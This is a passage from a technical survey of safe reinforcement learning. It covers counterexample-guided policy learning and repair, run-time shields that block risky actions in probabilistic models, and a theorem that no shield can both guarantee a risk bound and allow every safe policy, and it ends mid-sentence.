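In the 8 by 8 grid, the expert had a risk of 24.6% and its imitator 82.6%. Zhou and Li report corrected policies with risks of 19.0% for $\nu=0.2$ and 4.2% for $\nu=0.05$, both lower than the expert's. The rewards learned for $\nu=0.2$ were low in the unsafe cells, as they should be.

The imitator's 10,000 demonstrations include only the expert's successful runs. This expert would need about 13,300 attempts to produce that many, so the demonstrations omit roughly 3,300 failures. Omitting them also distorts the imitator's target, because the average features of the successful runs differ from the expert's average over all runs. There may be no policy that attains this target, since no policy can guarantee favorable chance outcomes.

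Two further experiments used simulated control tasks from the OpenAI Gym collection. In cart-pole, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. A state is bad if the pole leans more than 20° to one side while the cart is more than 0.3 from the centre on the same side. The learner received 2,000 demonstrations that lasted all 200 steps without reaching a bad state.

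| Policy | Computed risk | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| imitation only | 49.1% | 165 |
| safest policy | 0.0% | 8 |
| CEGAL, $\nu=0.30$ | 17.2% | 121 |
| CEGAL, $\nu=0.25$ | 9.3% | 136 |
| CEGAL, $\nu=0.20$ | 17.2% | 122 |
| CEGAL, $\nu=0.15$ | 6.9% | 118 |
| CEGAL, $\nu=0.10$ | 7.2% | 136 |
| CEGAL, $\nu=0.05$ | 0.04% | 83 |

The safest policy lets the pole fall before the cart has moved far. At $\nu=0.1$, CEGAL reduced the risk from 49.1% to 7.2%, but the pole stayed up for 136 steps instead of 165. At $\nu=0.05$, the risk was 0.04% and the pole stayed up for 83 steps.

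CEGAL did not find the best policy for each threshold. The policy for $\nu=0.1$ also meets every higher threshold, and it is safer and lasts longer than the policies CEGAL returned for 0.3 and 0.2. The result seems to depend as much on which policies the search happens to propose as on the threshold.

In mountain-car, a car has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill within 66 steps, and a state is bad if the car drives too fast near either edge. The policy learned by imitation alone reached the top in 54 steps on average, with a risk of 69.2%. At $\nu=0.5$ the figures were 55 steps and 47.2%, and at $\nu=0.3$ they were 64 steps and 18.9%. At $\nu=0.2$ the car never reached the top, and the risk was 4.9%, well below the permitted 20%.

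The guarantees for the pole and the car apply only to the models that Zhou and Li built from sampled data, whereas the average step counts come from 5,000 runs in the simulated task itself.

The experiments show that the loop can produce safe policies that still do the task. They don't show how much the counterexamples contribute, because Zhou and Li compared CEGAL only with pure imitation and with the safest policy. A learner with the same verifier and a simple penalty for unsafe states might have done as well. *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhao, 2022) later extended the method to several agents that share one environment.

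### Practice environments built from counterexamples

CEGAL needs a model before learning starts. In *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, Ji and Filieri (2023) consider an agent that starts with no information about its environment and discovers bad states only by entering them. Their method alternates between exploring the environment and training offline on counterexamples.

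While the agent explores, a statistical test tracks how often it fails. When the evidence that the failure rate exceeds $\nu$ is strong enough, exploration stops and the following steps begin:

1. The method divides the states seen so far into boxes. Every known bad state lies in a box marked unsafe, and a limited share of safe states may end up in such boxes too.
2. The boxes become the states of a small MDP, with transition probabilities estimated from the recorded runs.
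3. A solver finds a critical subsystem with as few transitions as possible. To obtain different ones, the method forbids some of the transitions already chosen and solves the problem again.
4. The agent practises inside each subsystem, on transitions that it recorded earlier. Whenever it reaches a bad state, it receives a penalty, which also lowers the value of the actions that led there.

The agent then returns to the real environment. On an MDP, a violated bound shows only that some policy is dangerous, and that policy may not be the agent's. Ji and Filieri therefore describe a way to favour counterexamples that contain actions the agent is likely to choose.

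They tested the method in four environments, in two of which positions vary continuously. The small MDPs had 30 to 149 states, and finding one counterexample took between 0.08 and 3.9 seconds on average. The comparison was with standard reinforcement learning:

| Environment | Safety rate required | Standard learner | With counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with two goals | 0.80 | 0.299 | 0.572 |
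| Slippery frozen lake | 0.65 | 0.339 | 0.443 |
| Grid with continuous positions | 0.80 | 0.548 | 0.687 |
| Mars rover | 0.80 | 0.681 | 0.775 |

Ji and Filieri report an average reduction in safety violations of 40.3%, but that figure is the average relative increase in the safety rate. Failures fell by about 29% on average, with drops from 70.1% to 42.8% in the first grid and from 31.9% to 22.5% for the rover. All four safety rates in the table remain below the required level, although Ji and Filieri report that the agent in the first grid exceeded it later in training and needed no more offline practice after 1,000 episodes. The rover's reward fell from 0.947 to 0.86, while the other rewards rose slightly.

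The standard learners did not get this extra practice, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of the counterexamples from the value of replaying past failures in general.

### Repairing a finished policy

Repair starts from a policy that already does its task well and changes it only as much as safety requires. The counterexample narrows the search to the states on the violating runs, but it doesn't show which decision is at fault. For example, when the vehicle takes both short cuts, one of its three violating runs ends at the crossing, where the controller has no choice. The excess risk of each action does show which decision is at fault, because it is 0 wherever no safer action was available.

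For $\nu=0.2$, the vehicle's risk has to fall from 0.271 to at most 0.2. Suppose the repaired policy still takes the first short cut but takes the second only with probability $q$. Its risk is

$$0.19+0.081\,q,$$

so $q$ can be at most 0.123. Taking each short cut with probability 0.57 also works. By the accounting rule, any repair that uses the whole allowance takes 0.1/0.09 ≈ 1.11 short cuts per run on average, since each adds an excess risk of 0.09 and the allowance is 0.1. A network that can't randomise has to give up one short cut entirely, which lowers the risk to 0.19.

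In a larger model, changing the policy in one state can send more runs into other dangerous states, so the model checker has to test the repaired policy again.

Repair is harder when the controller can't see the full state and has to rely on memory. In *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2019) train a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step. They turn its behaviour into a finite-state controller that a model checker can test, use the test results to train the network further, and repeat the process.

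CPLUS, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, instead uses counterexamples to correct the memory by separating histories that it had wrongly merged. In both methods, the guarantee applies only to the controller that the model checker tested.

### Failures during training

None of these tests protects a system that is still learning in the real world. Zhou and Li's CEGAL avoids this problem by computing and rejecting unsafe policies inside a model, where failures do no harm, but it needs a good model before training starts.

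Ji and Filieri build their model from the agent's real experience, so the agent has to fail before the first counterexample can be found. Offline practice then lowers the estimated value of dangerous actions but never blocks them. The agent also picks a random action with some probability at every step, and that action may be one that has already led to failure.

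## Shields that judge one action at a time

A shield blocks or replaces a controller's actions at run time. It can stop an exploring agent from repeating an action that has already led to failure, and it also works on a controller that has finished training. The simplest shields are local checks, which look up how dangerous an action is in the current state and compare the result with a limit.

### Offering actions and replacing them

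A pre-shield gives the controller a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the controller has chosen and replaces it if it is not allowed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes both arrangements.

Pre-shields and post-shields can each be converted into the other. According to Heck and colleagues, the pre-shield that matches a given post-shield allows exactly the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged. Converting a pre-shield into a post-shield requires a rule for replacements. Their rule restricts the controller to the safest actions in the state and keeps the relative weights of those actions. If a controller picks three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the last two are among the safest, the replacement picks these two with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

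During training, the choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield depends on the learning algorithm. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pre-shield needs an algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and several common algorithms have a version that does. A post-shield works with any algorithm, but the agent's estimates become wrong if the shield executes a different action and the agent credits the reward to the one it chose. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action that the shield executed.

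Alshiekh and colleagues discuss having the agent assign the rejected action either a penalty or the reward that its replacement earned. With either method, the final policy may still pick unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. They also suggest that the agent rank its actions so that the shield can execute the highest-ranked safe one.

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents that trained under a shield outperformed agents that received one only after training. A likely reason is that the second group had learned to rely on actions that the shield then replaced.

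### The classical shield

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues enforces the requirement that nothing bad ever happens. It ignores probabilities and treats the environment as an opponent that can bring about any outcome the model considers possible. The algorithm works backwards from the bad states:

1. Mark every bad state as dangerous.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
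3. Repeat step 2 until no new states turn up.
4. In each unmarked state, allow exactly the actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

Step 2 marks every state that has no allowed action. Every unmarked state therefore has at least one, so a run that starts in an unmarked state never fails.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second, consumption removes 0 to 1, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. At low levels it keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow could drain 3 litres. The agent's task is to save energy, but the shield needs only a coarse model of the parts that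 matter for safety, which can leave out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level.

The method also interferes as little as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next.

The weakness of this approach is that it counts any harm that could happen, however unlikely. A car that treats oncoming traffic as an opponent cannot use a two-lane road, because another driver might swerve at any time. For the vehicle with two short cuts, the algorithm marks every state, since the crossing can always end badly.

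In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a simulated drone had to deliver a package on a grid where wind blew it off course with a probability of 5% in each cell. Their shields limited the risk over the next 20 steps. A limit of zero forced the drone to fly all the way around a building. Limits of 3% and 5% let it fly between the buildings, and the agent learned faster and collected more reward than under the strict shield or without a shield.

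### How the δ-shield works

Jansen and colleagues designed their shield for settings where some risk is unavoidable. One agent, such as the player in Pac-Man, shares a network of corridors with others whose behaviour it cannot control. The method has four steps:

1. **Learn how the others behave.** The program watches each of the other agents in small arenas and counts which way it turns. It doesn't distinguish every position of the player but groups positions into zones, such as "near and to the north". Dividing the counts by their total gives the probability of each turn.
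2. **Build a model for safety only.** Its states record where everyone is and whose turn it is. They leave out which dots the player has already eaten, because this affects the score but not the danger. Each dot would double the number of states. For one maze, the model shrinks from about $10^{50}$ states to about $10^{12}$.
3. **Compute the action risks.** For each decision, Storm calculates the lowest probability of a collision within ten steps after each possible move. It treats each decision separately and leaves out ghosts that are too far away to matter. The largest maze took 269,426 such calculations and about five and a half hours on one processor core.
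4. **Compare each action with the safest one.** With a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ if

$$\delta\cdot Q_{\min}(s,a)\le V_{\min}(s).$$

At $\delta=1$ only the safest actions pass, and at $\delta=0$ every action does. At $\delta=0.5$ an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has an action available. The shield stores the risks in a table, so $\delta$ can be changed during a run without recalculating them. Jansen and colleagues use this to loosen the shield when the agent's score stops improving and tighten it again once the agent makes progress.

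If a ghost never takes a certain turn during the observations in step 1, that turn gets a probability of zero, and the shield does not account for its danger.

### What the rule permits over several steps

Suppose that the action risks cover the whole remaining run and not just ten steps. An allowed action then has an action risk of at most $V_{\min}(s)/\delta$. Since the action risk is the average minimal risk of the next state, each allowed step multiplies the minimal risk by at most $1/\delta$ on average. After $n$ allowed steps,

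$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\min}(s_n)]\le\frac{V_{\min}(s_0)}{\delta^{\,n}}.$$

If the controller follows the safest policy from then on, the left side is its total risk. At $\delta=0.5$, ten allowed steps can multiply the risk by up to 1,024, although the risk can never exceed 1.

A controller can reach this limit. For example, a van might be on an icy mountain road with a series of stops. At each stop it can turn back, which ends the trip, or climb safely to the next stop. Turning back at the first stop leads to a crash with probability 0.001, and this probability doubles with each further stop. Climbing to the next stop and turning back there is exactly twice as risky as turning back now, so a shield with $\delta=0.5$ allows the climb every time. After nine climbs, the van faces a descent with a crash probability of 0.512.

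This inequality guarantees a global bound $\nu$ over $n$ steps only if $\delta\ge(V_{\min}(s_0)/\nu)^{1/n}$. With a minimal risk of 0.1, a threshold of 0.2 and 200 steps, $\delta$ must be at least 0.9965. Each action could be at most 0.35% riskier than the safest one, in relative terms, which is hardly different from allowing only the safest.

The vehicle with two short cuts shows why Heck and colleagues describe $\delta$ as hard to tune. Each short cut has an action risk of 0.19 against a minimal risk of 0.1, and 0.1/0.19 ≈ 0.526. The shield therefore allows both short cuts if $\delta$ is at most 0.526, for a total risk of 0.271, and neither if $\delta$ is higher, for a risk of 0.1. No value of $\delta$ allows exactly one short cut, although taking one would make the best use of a threshold of 0.2.

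Heck and colleagues extend the rule to randomised controllers by applying it to the average risk of the random choice. At $\delta=0.6$, their version prevents a controller from taking a short cut with certainty but lets it decide by coin toss, which has an average action risk of 0.145. A vehicle that tosses a coin before each short cut fails with probability 0.18775, which is within the threshold. But the shield allows each short cut with a probability of up to 0.74, and a vehicle that uses this maximum both times fails with probability 0.228.

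### Ratios, differences and fixed limits

The rule behaves oddly when the minimal risk is either zero or at least $\delta$. If it is zero, the rule allows only actions with zero risk, for any $\delta>0$. A vehicle that can park with no risk is then not allowed to drive on, even if driving has only a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash. If the minimal risk is at least $\delta$, the rule allows every action. With $\delta=0.5$, a controller whose safest action fails half the time may choose one that is certain to fail.

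The additive variant limits the difference instead of the ratio. It allows an action if its excess risk is at most $\delta$:

$$Q_{\min}(s,a)-V_{\min}(s)\le\delta.$$

A higher $\delta$ makes the shield more permissive under this rule but stricter under the multiplicative one. By the accounting rule for excess risks, the total risk over $n$ steps is at most $V_{\min}(s_0)+n\delta$, so the bound grows by a fixed amount per step instead of by a fixed factor. This bound is still too weak for long runs. At $\delta=0.05$, for example, the shield may let a vehicle that could have parked safely drive on with a 5% risk at every step.

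A further variant compares probabilities of staying safe. In *Towards Responsible AI*, the shield allows an action if its best chance of avoiding the bad states is at least $\lambda$ times the best chance available in that state:

$$1-Q_{\min}(s,a)\ge\lambda\,(1-V_{\min}(s)).$$

A shield can also impose a fixed limit on $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ without comparing the action to the safest one. The following table gives the highest action risk that each rule allows.

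| Minimal risk in the state | Multiplicative, $\delta=0.5$ | Additive, $\delta=0.05$ | Ratio of safe outcomes, $\lambda=0.95$ | Fixed limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.0595 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.145 | no action allowed |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.525 | no action allowed |

The fixed limit is strictest in the most dangerous states, which is often what a designer wants, but the shield needs a fallback for states where no action meets the limit.

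An example in the thesis shows that a shield based on the ratio of safe outcomes can allow behavior that is certain to fail. In a version with suitable numbers, a controller can either stop, which ends the run with a 1% risk of failure, or try again, which fails with probability 5% and otherwise returns to the same state. Trying again has an action risk of 0.05 + 0.95 · 0.01 = 0.0595, exactly the limit in the second row of the table. The shield therefore allows it every time, and a controller that never stops is certain to fail. The same construction works for every $\lambda$ below 1.

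### Pac-Man and a warehouse

In 2020, Jansen and colleagues compared agents with and without the shield over 300 training games. In Pac-Man, the agent gained 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point for each step and 500 for being caught.

| Maze size and ghosts | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield | Score without shield | Score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
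| 9 × 7, one ghost | 0.04 | 0.84 | –360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 0.04 | 0.40 | –196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 0.01 | 0.07 | –221 | –41 |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 0.00 | 0.00 | –129 | 340 |

With four ghosts, the shield helped the player survive longer but not win. With the shield, an average score of 340 after the penalty for being caught means the player collected at least 84 dots per game. A similar calculation gives at least 37 without the shield.

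The ten-step horizon may not be the only cause of the poor results with three or four ghosts. Jansen and colleagues also computed the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results as if they were independent. Suppose the player is in a corridor with a ghost approaching from each end. The player could escape either ghost alone by running the other way, so each separate calculation can give a low minimal risk even though the player cannot escape both.

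In the second task, a fork-lift truck had to collect packages in a warehouse and avoid other trucks. The most dangerous area was around the exit, so the shield covered only the crossings closest to it. The share of games that ended successfully rose from 0.16 without a shield to 0.31 with two shielded crossings and 0.71 with eight. Shielding more than eight made little further difference.

The shield reduced failures during training in both tasks, but the results do not bound the risk. Each failure rate comes from one learning algorithm, which used a few simple features and chose at random 5% of the time. Another controller could take the riskiest allowed action at every opportunity and fail far more often under the same shield. The rule also sets no threshold $\nu$ for the whole run, so there was no global requirement to meet.

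Jansen and colleagues mention a stricter alternative that rules out the series of bad choices they warned about. It allows an action only if the probability of failure is at most $\nu$ even when the most dangerous policy takes over afterwards. This gives a global bound, since the first allowed action limits the risk of everything that can follow.

For the vehicle at $\nu=0.2$, the stricter rule works well. In $s_0$ it blocks the short cut, which could lead to a total risk of 0.271, and allows the cautious action, which could lead to at most 0.19. In $s_1$ it allows both actions. At $\nu=0.15$, however, it blocks both actions in $s_0$, because the vehicle might still take the second short cut after the cautious action. The vehicle then cannot set off, although a policy with a risk of 0.1 exists.

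### Why designers still use local rules

A local shield takes little computation because, for a fixed horizon, the time to compute its table grows only in proportion to the numbers of states, actions and steps, and the table is computed only once for all of training. An agent that avoids early failures can gather more experience in the states that matter for its task.

Learning algorithms that are guaranteed to find an optimal policy in an MDP keep this guarantee under a fixed shield, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP. Könighofer and colleagues point out that the guarantee requires a shield that does not change over time. Jansen and colleagues loosened and tightened $\delta$ during training, which changes the shield, so the guarantee no longer applies.

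Könighofer and her co-authors also defend the local rule on principle. They consider a small MDP where a policy meets the requirement only if it takes a risky action at most once. They would let a shield allow the action again after the agent has survived it, because the agent could still act safely afterwards, and they accept that a shielded policy may therefore break the requirement. They object to keeping a record of past risks because it blocks actions over risks that have already passed without harm.

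The argument has some merit for a single run, because the second short cut is equally dangerous for a vehicle that survived the first and one that avoided it. But the global bound applies to the failure rate across all runs. If 1,000 vehicles set off and all take both short cuts, about 271 fail on average, while the requirement permits 200. A local rule is therefore not enough for a designer who has promised a maximum failure rate, though it may be enough for one who only wants fewer accidents in training.

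### Current tools

Until recently, using such a shield took a lot of programming. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present tempestpy, a Python library that connects standard learning software to Tempest, a shield generator based on Storm. They know of no other available tool that generates shields for probabilistic environments.

The user supplies a model in PRISM's language, a query such as the minimal probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, and a risk limit such as 0.05. The library computes the action risks once, before training, and wraps the environment in a pre-shield or post-shield. The pre-shield allows every action whose risk is within the limit. If there are none, it allows the least risky actions. For the post-shield, the user chooses how to replace a rejected action, for example by braking. Another function must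 translate what the agent observes into a state of the model.

Writing the model is usually the hard part, so Pranger and Könighofer also provide MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds that generates the models automatically. The grids can contain slippery tiles, controls that sometimes repeat an action, and moving opponents. If there are opponents, the tool computes the risk by assuming they behave in the most harmful way, instead of learning how they usually behave.

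Results on two benchmarks, each averaged over five training runs, show the effect. In the first, the agent has to reach a goal along slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10% chance of slipping in the direction a tile tilts. Under limits of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agent earned high rewards early and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. In the second, the agent has to avoid a patrolling opponent. The shielded agent, with a limit of zero, quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent reliably.

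The specified threshold limits the risk of each action, assuming the safest possible actions follow. Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield provably enforces this threshold, and the tool's algorithms make the computed risks reliable. The threshold bounds the risk of the whole run only in the second benchmark, where it is zero.

The tool also stores every state of the model individually, so it can only handle small state spaces. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add methods that represent many states at once.

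## Why no shield can both guarantee a risk bound and allow every safe policy

A local shield can let the total risk exceed the threshold because it keeps no record of the risk already taken. For the vehicle with two optional short cuts, adding memory fixes this if the vehicle never randomises. At $\nu=0.2$, a shield with memory can block the second short cut whenever the vehicle has taken the first. This stops the unsafe deterministic policy from taking both short cuts and leaves all three safe ones unchanged.

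Heck and colleagues prove that for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which any shield that guarantees the global bound, however much memory it has, must interfere with some safe policy.

### A coin toss with a fatal action on each side

The proof uses a small MDP. A run starts with a fair coin toss. Heads leads to one state and tails to another, and both states offer two actions. The harmless action ends the run safely, and the fatal action always leads to a bad state.

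The threshold is $\nu=0.5$. A policy that takes the fatal action only after heads, or only after tails, fails in half of its runs, so it is safe. A policy that takes the fatal action after both outcomes always fails.

Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function that takes the history of the current run and the controller's next choice, and returns the choice that the system executes. A choice gives a probability to each action, so if a vehicle decides by coin toss, its history records the odds as well as the action that came up. The history does not include what the controller would have done in states that the run did not visit.

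They then place two demands on the shield:

- **Strong safety.** Whatever policy the controller follows, the shielded policy reaches a bad state with probability at most $\nu$.
- **Strong permissiveness.** If the controller's policy is already safe, the shield never changes any of its choices.

Suppose some shield meets both demands. The coin comes up heads, and the controller chooses the fatal action. The shield can either change this choice or allow it.

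Suppose the shield changes the fatal action after heads. It must then make the same change for a controller that takes the fatal action only after heads, because after heads it receives exactly the same inputs from both controllers. The second controller's policy is safe, so changing its action violates strong permissiveness.

If the shield allows the fatal action after heads, a controller may take that action after both outcomes. The shield must then change the action after tails to make the policy safe. But a controller that takes the fatal action only after tails already has a safe policy, and the shield changes its action too because it receives the same inputs. This again violates strong permissiveness, so no shield can both guarantee the risk bound and allow every safe policy.

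Heck and colleagues extend the proof to other thresholds by adding a random step before the coin toss. For $\nu=0.2$, for example, a run could fail immediately with probability 0.1, end safely with probability 0.7, and reach the coin with probability 0.2. The total risk is then at most 0.2 exactly when the risk from the coin toss onwards is at most 0.5.

### Safe policies that combine into an unsafe one

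The proof uses a general property of shields. If a shield allows two policies, it also allows every policy whose possible histories each match one of the two. Heck and colleagues call this history mixing. A shield that allows one policy to take the fatal action after heads and another to take it after tails therefore also allows a policy that takes it after both. The set of safe policies does not have this property, so no shield can allow exactly the safe policies.

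Junges and colleagues found a similar problem with fixed sets of allowed actions, where safe policies combined into an unsafe one. Memory can prevent some of these combinations, because a vehicle that took the first short cut has a different history from one that skipped it. Memory does not help with the coin, because the history of a run that comes up heads does not include what happens after tails.

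A controller's own randomness can play the part of the coin. Suppose that the vehicle tosses a coin to decide on the first short cut. It can then follow any of these rules for the second:

| When it takes the second short cut | Total risk |
|---|---|
| only if it took the first | 0.1855 |
| only if it skipped the first | 0.19 |
| in both cases | 0.2305 |

At $\nu=0.2$, the first two policies are safe and the third is not. The shield with memory described at the start therefore fails once the vehicle may randomise. To guarantee the bound, it has to block the second short cut in at least one of the two cases, which interferes with a safe policy.

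### What the theorem takes for granted

This conflict arises only when the threshold is positive. At $\nu=0$, a fatal action after heads breaks the bound whatever the controller does after tails, so the shield can block that action without information about the other branch. The classical shield can therefore guarantee the bound and still allow every safe policy.

The theorem also applies only to shields without access to the policy. With access, a model checker could compute the policy's total risk before the run. The shield would leave a safe policy alone and replace an unsafe one with the safest policy, which would meet both requirements. But every training update would require another check, and the policy's induced chain would have to be small enough to analyse. Heck and colleagues regard independence from the policy as what distinguishes shielding from methods that construct a policy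 together with its proof of safety.

A shield could learn something about the policy from earlier runs, but it would have no such information during the first run, and a learning controller may behave differently from one run to the next.

Another way around the theorem is to require more information from the controller. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) proves, under mild assumptions, that its shield allows all safe policies and no others. The controller chooses an action and also decides how much of the permitted risk to assign to each possible next state. Before the coin toss, a controller that plans to take the fatal action only after heads would assign a risk of 1 to heads and 0 to tails, which averages 0.5. This does not contradict the theorem, because the controller has already committed to a risk level for the branch that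 the run will not take.

Finally, strong permissiveness is a demanding requirement because the shield must allow every safe policy, including useless ones and ones that differ only in what they do on rare branches. A learner needs only one good safe policy to remain available, but the designer usually does not know which one that is before training.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Because the two demands are incompatible, Heck and colleagues describe one shield that keeps strong permissiveness and another that keeps strong safety. Both shields calculate a total along the current history $h=s_0\,d_1\,a_1\,s_1\dots s_t$, where $d_{k+1}$ is the choice made in $s_k$ and $d_{t+1}$ is the choice being checked. Let $h|_k$ be the first $k$ steps of the history and $\Pr(h|_k)$ their probability, given the choices made. For a randomised choice $d$, $Q_{\min}(s,d)$ is the average risk of its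 actions.

The optimistic shield uses the incurred risk,

$$\textit{irisk}(h,d_{t+1})=\sum_{k=0}^{t}\Pr(h|_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k,d_{k+1})-V_{\min}(s_k)\big).$$

The bracket is the excess risk of the choice made in $s_k$, so this is the accounting sum restricted to one history. The shield allows the choice if

$$\textit{irisk}(h,d_{t+1})\le \nu-V_{\min}(s_0).$$

The pessimistic shield uses the incurred safety, which measures how much safer the choices were than the most dangerous ones:

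$$\textit{isafety}(h,d_{t+1})=\sum_{k=0}^{t}\Pr(h|_k)\,\big(V_{\max}(s_k)-Q_{\max}(s_k,d_{k+1})\big).$$

Here $Q_{\max}$ is defined like $Q_{\min}$, but with the most dangerous policy taking over after the choice. The shield allows the choice if

$$\textit{isafety}(h,d_{t+1})\ge V_{\max}(s_0)-\nu.$$

Each shield tests the controller's choice and, if the choice fails, restricts the controller to the safest actions in the current state. The optimistic calculation treats the controller as taking the safest actions on all branches outside the current history, and the pessimistic calculation treats it as taking the most dangerous ones.

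Heck and colleagues consider the vehicle that decides by coin toss whether to take the first short cut, with $\nu=0.2$. The coin toss has an average action risk of 0.5 · 0.19 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.145, so the incurred risk is 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045. The optimistic shield permits the coin toss because this is below the allowance of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

For the pessimistic shield, $V_{\max}(s_0)=0.271$. If the most dangerous policy takes over after the coin toss, the total risk is 0.5 · 0.271 + 0.5 · 0.19 = 0.2305. The incurred safety is 0.271 – 0.2305 = 0.0405. The shield requires at least 0.271 – 0.2 = 0.071, so it blocks the coin toss.

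The figure of 0.2305 is for a vehicle that tosses a coin to decide on the first short cut and then always takes the second. The pessimistic shield blocks the coin toss because the vehicle could go on to do this. The optimistic shield allows both the toss and the second short cut. If the vehicle took the first short cut and survived, which has probability 0.45, taking the second brings the incurred risk to 0.045 + 0.45 · 0.09 = 0.0855. If it skipped the first, which has probability 0.5, taking the second brings the incurred risk to 0.045 + 0.5 · 0.09 = 0.09. Both values are below the threshold of 0.1, so the shield allows the second short cut in both cases, and the policy's overall risk exceeds the threshold.

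### The weaker guarantees

The optimistic shield leaves every safe policy unchanged. A safe policy adds at most $\nu-V_{\min}(s_0)$ risk in total, and the risk incurred along any one history is only part of that total, so a safe policy always passes the test.

The optimistic shield is weakly safe rather than strongly safe. This means that for every history it permits, some safe policy makes the same choices along that history. That policy may have to behave differently on all other branches, as in the coin example, where the shield allows the fatal action after heads and also after tails.

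Weak safety can provide very little protection when a run has many possible branches. Suppose a system tosses ten fair coins and the controller then takes a fatal action whatever the result. Each of the 1,024 outcomes contributes an incurred risk of 1/1,024, or about 0.00098. This is below a threshold of 0.001, so the optimistic shield allows the fatal action every time, and the run is certain to fail.

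The pessimistic shield has strong safety. The incurred safety along one history is at most the total amount by which the policy is safer than the most dangerous policy. Once the incurred safety reaches $V_{\max}(s_0)-\nu$, the policy's total risk is at most $\nu$, whatever happens on the other branches. If the incurred safety never reaches that level, the shield permits only the safest actions throughout.

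This shield is guaranteed to be weakly permissive, which means it changes a choice only if some unsafe policy is consistent with the controller's choices so far. This condition is often met. In the coin example, the shield blocks the fatal action after both outcomes. At $\nu=0.2$, it stops the vehicle from taking the first short cut, even though taking the first and skipping the second would be safe. It allows the second short cut if the vehicle skipped the first.

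Unlike the stricter rule that Jansen and colleagues mention, the pessimistic shield always leaves the safest actions available.

The δ-shield, which compares an action's risk with that of the safest action, lacks even the weak guarantees. Suppose $\nu=0.2$ and the initial state has two actions, the safest with a failure probability of 0.2 and the other with 0.28. At $\delta=0.5$, the δ-shield allows the riskier action, although no safe policy can take it with certainty. Conversely, if one action has no risk and the other has a risk of exactly $\nu$, every policy is safe, but the δ-shield blocks the risky action for any $\delta>0$. Heck and colleagues prove that examples of both kinds exist for all values of $\delta$ and $\nu$ strictly between 0 and 1.

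### Shields that cannot allow one more policy

A designer who insists on strong safety can still allow much more than the pessimistic shield does. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if allowing any additional policy would make it unsafe.

In the coin example there are infinitely many saturated shields. For any number $p$ between 0 and 1, one of them allows the fatal action with probability up to $p$ after heads and up to $1-p$ after tails. The highest possible risk is

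$$0.5\,p+0.5\,(1-p)=0.5.$$

The following table compares the saturated shield for $p=1$ with the other two shields.

| Fatal action taken | Risk | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Saturated, $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| after heads only | 0.5 | allowed | changed | allowed |
| after tails only | 0.5 | allowed | changed | changed |
| after both | 1 | allowed | changed | changed |

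No saturated shield is more permissive than another, since each allows policies that the other blocks. But one can be much more useful than another. At $p=0.5$, the shield changes every policy that takes the fatal action with certainty after either outcome. It is still saturated, because it allows policies that take the fatal action with probability 0.5 after both outcomes.

Dräger and colleagues study a related way of sharing out the risk, in which a permissive controller draws the set of allowed actions at random. They prove that such controllers are strictly more powerful than those that use fixed sets. In the coin example, after either heads or tails, the controller could allow both actions half of the time and only the harmless one otherwise. The total risk is then at most 0.5, but a policy that would always take the fatal action after heads can do so only half of the time.

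Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP with at least one safe policy has a saturated shield. For an MDP with loops, their proof relies on the axiom of choice, so it shows that the shield exists but gives no way to compute it. They also prove that the optimistic shield allows a choice after a given history exactly when some saturated shield does. Every saturated shield allows everything that the pessimistic shield allows, and they conjecture that the converse also holds, meaning that the pessimistic shield allows everything that all saturated shields allow.

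### Building a safe shield from a log

Although no algorithm for saturated shields is known in general, one can build a safe shield step by step and get closer to saturation with each step. The method needs a log of what a controller tried to do. Each entry consists of a history and the choice that the controller proposed at that point. The construction works as follows:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
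2. Take the next entry from the log and add it to the shield, together with the choices that lead to it.
3. Compute the highest risk of any policy that the enlarged shield allows.
4. Keep the addition if this risk is at most $\nu$, and discard it otherwise. Then return to step 2.

Step 3 ensures that the shield remains safe. For a history $h$ that ends in $s$, the highest risk is

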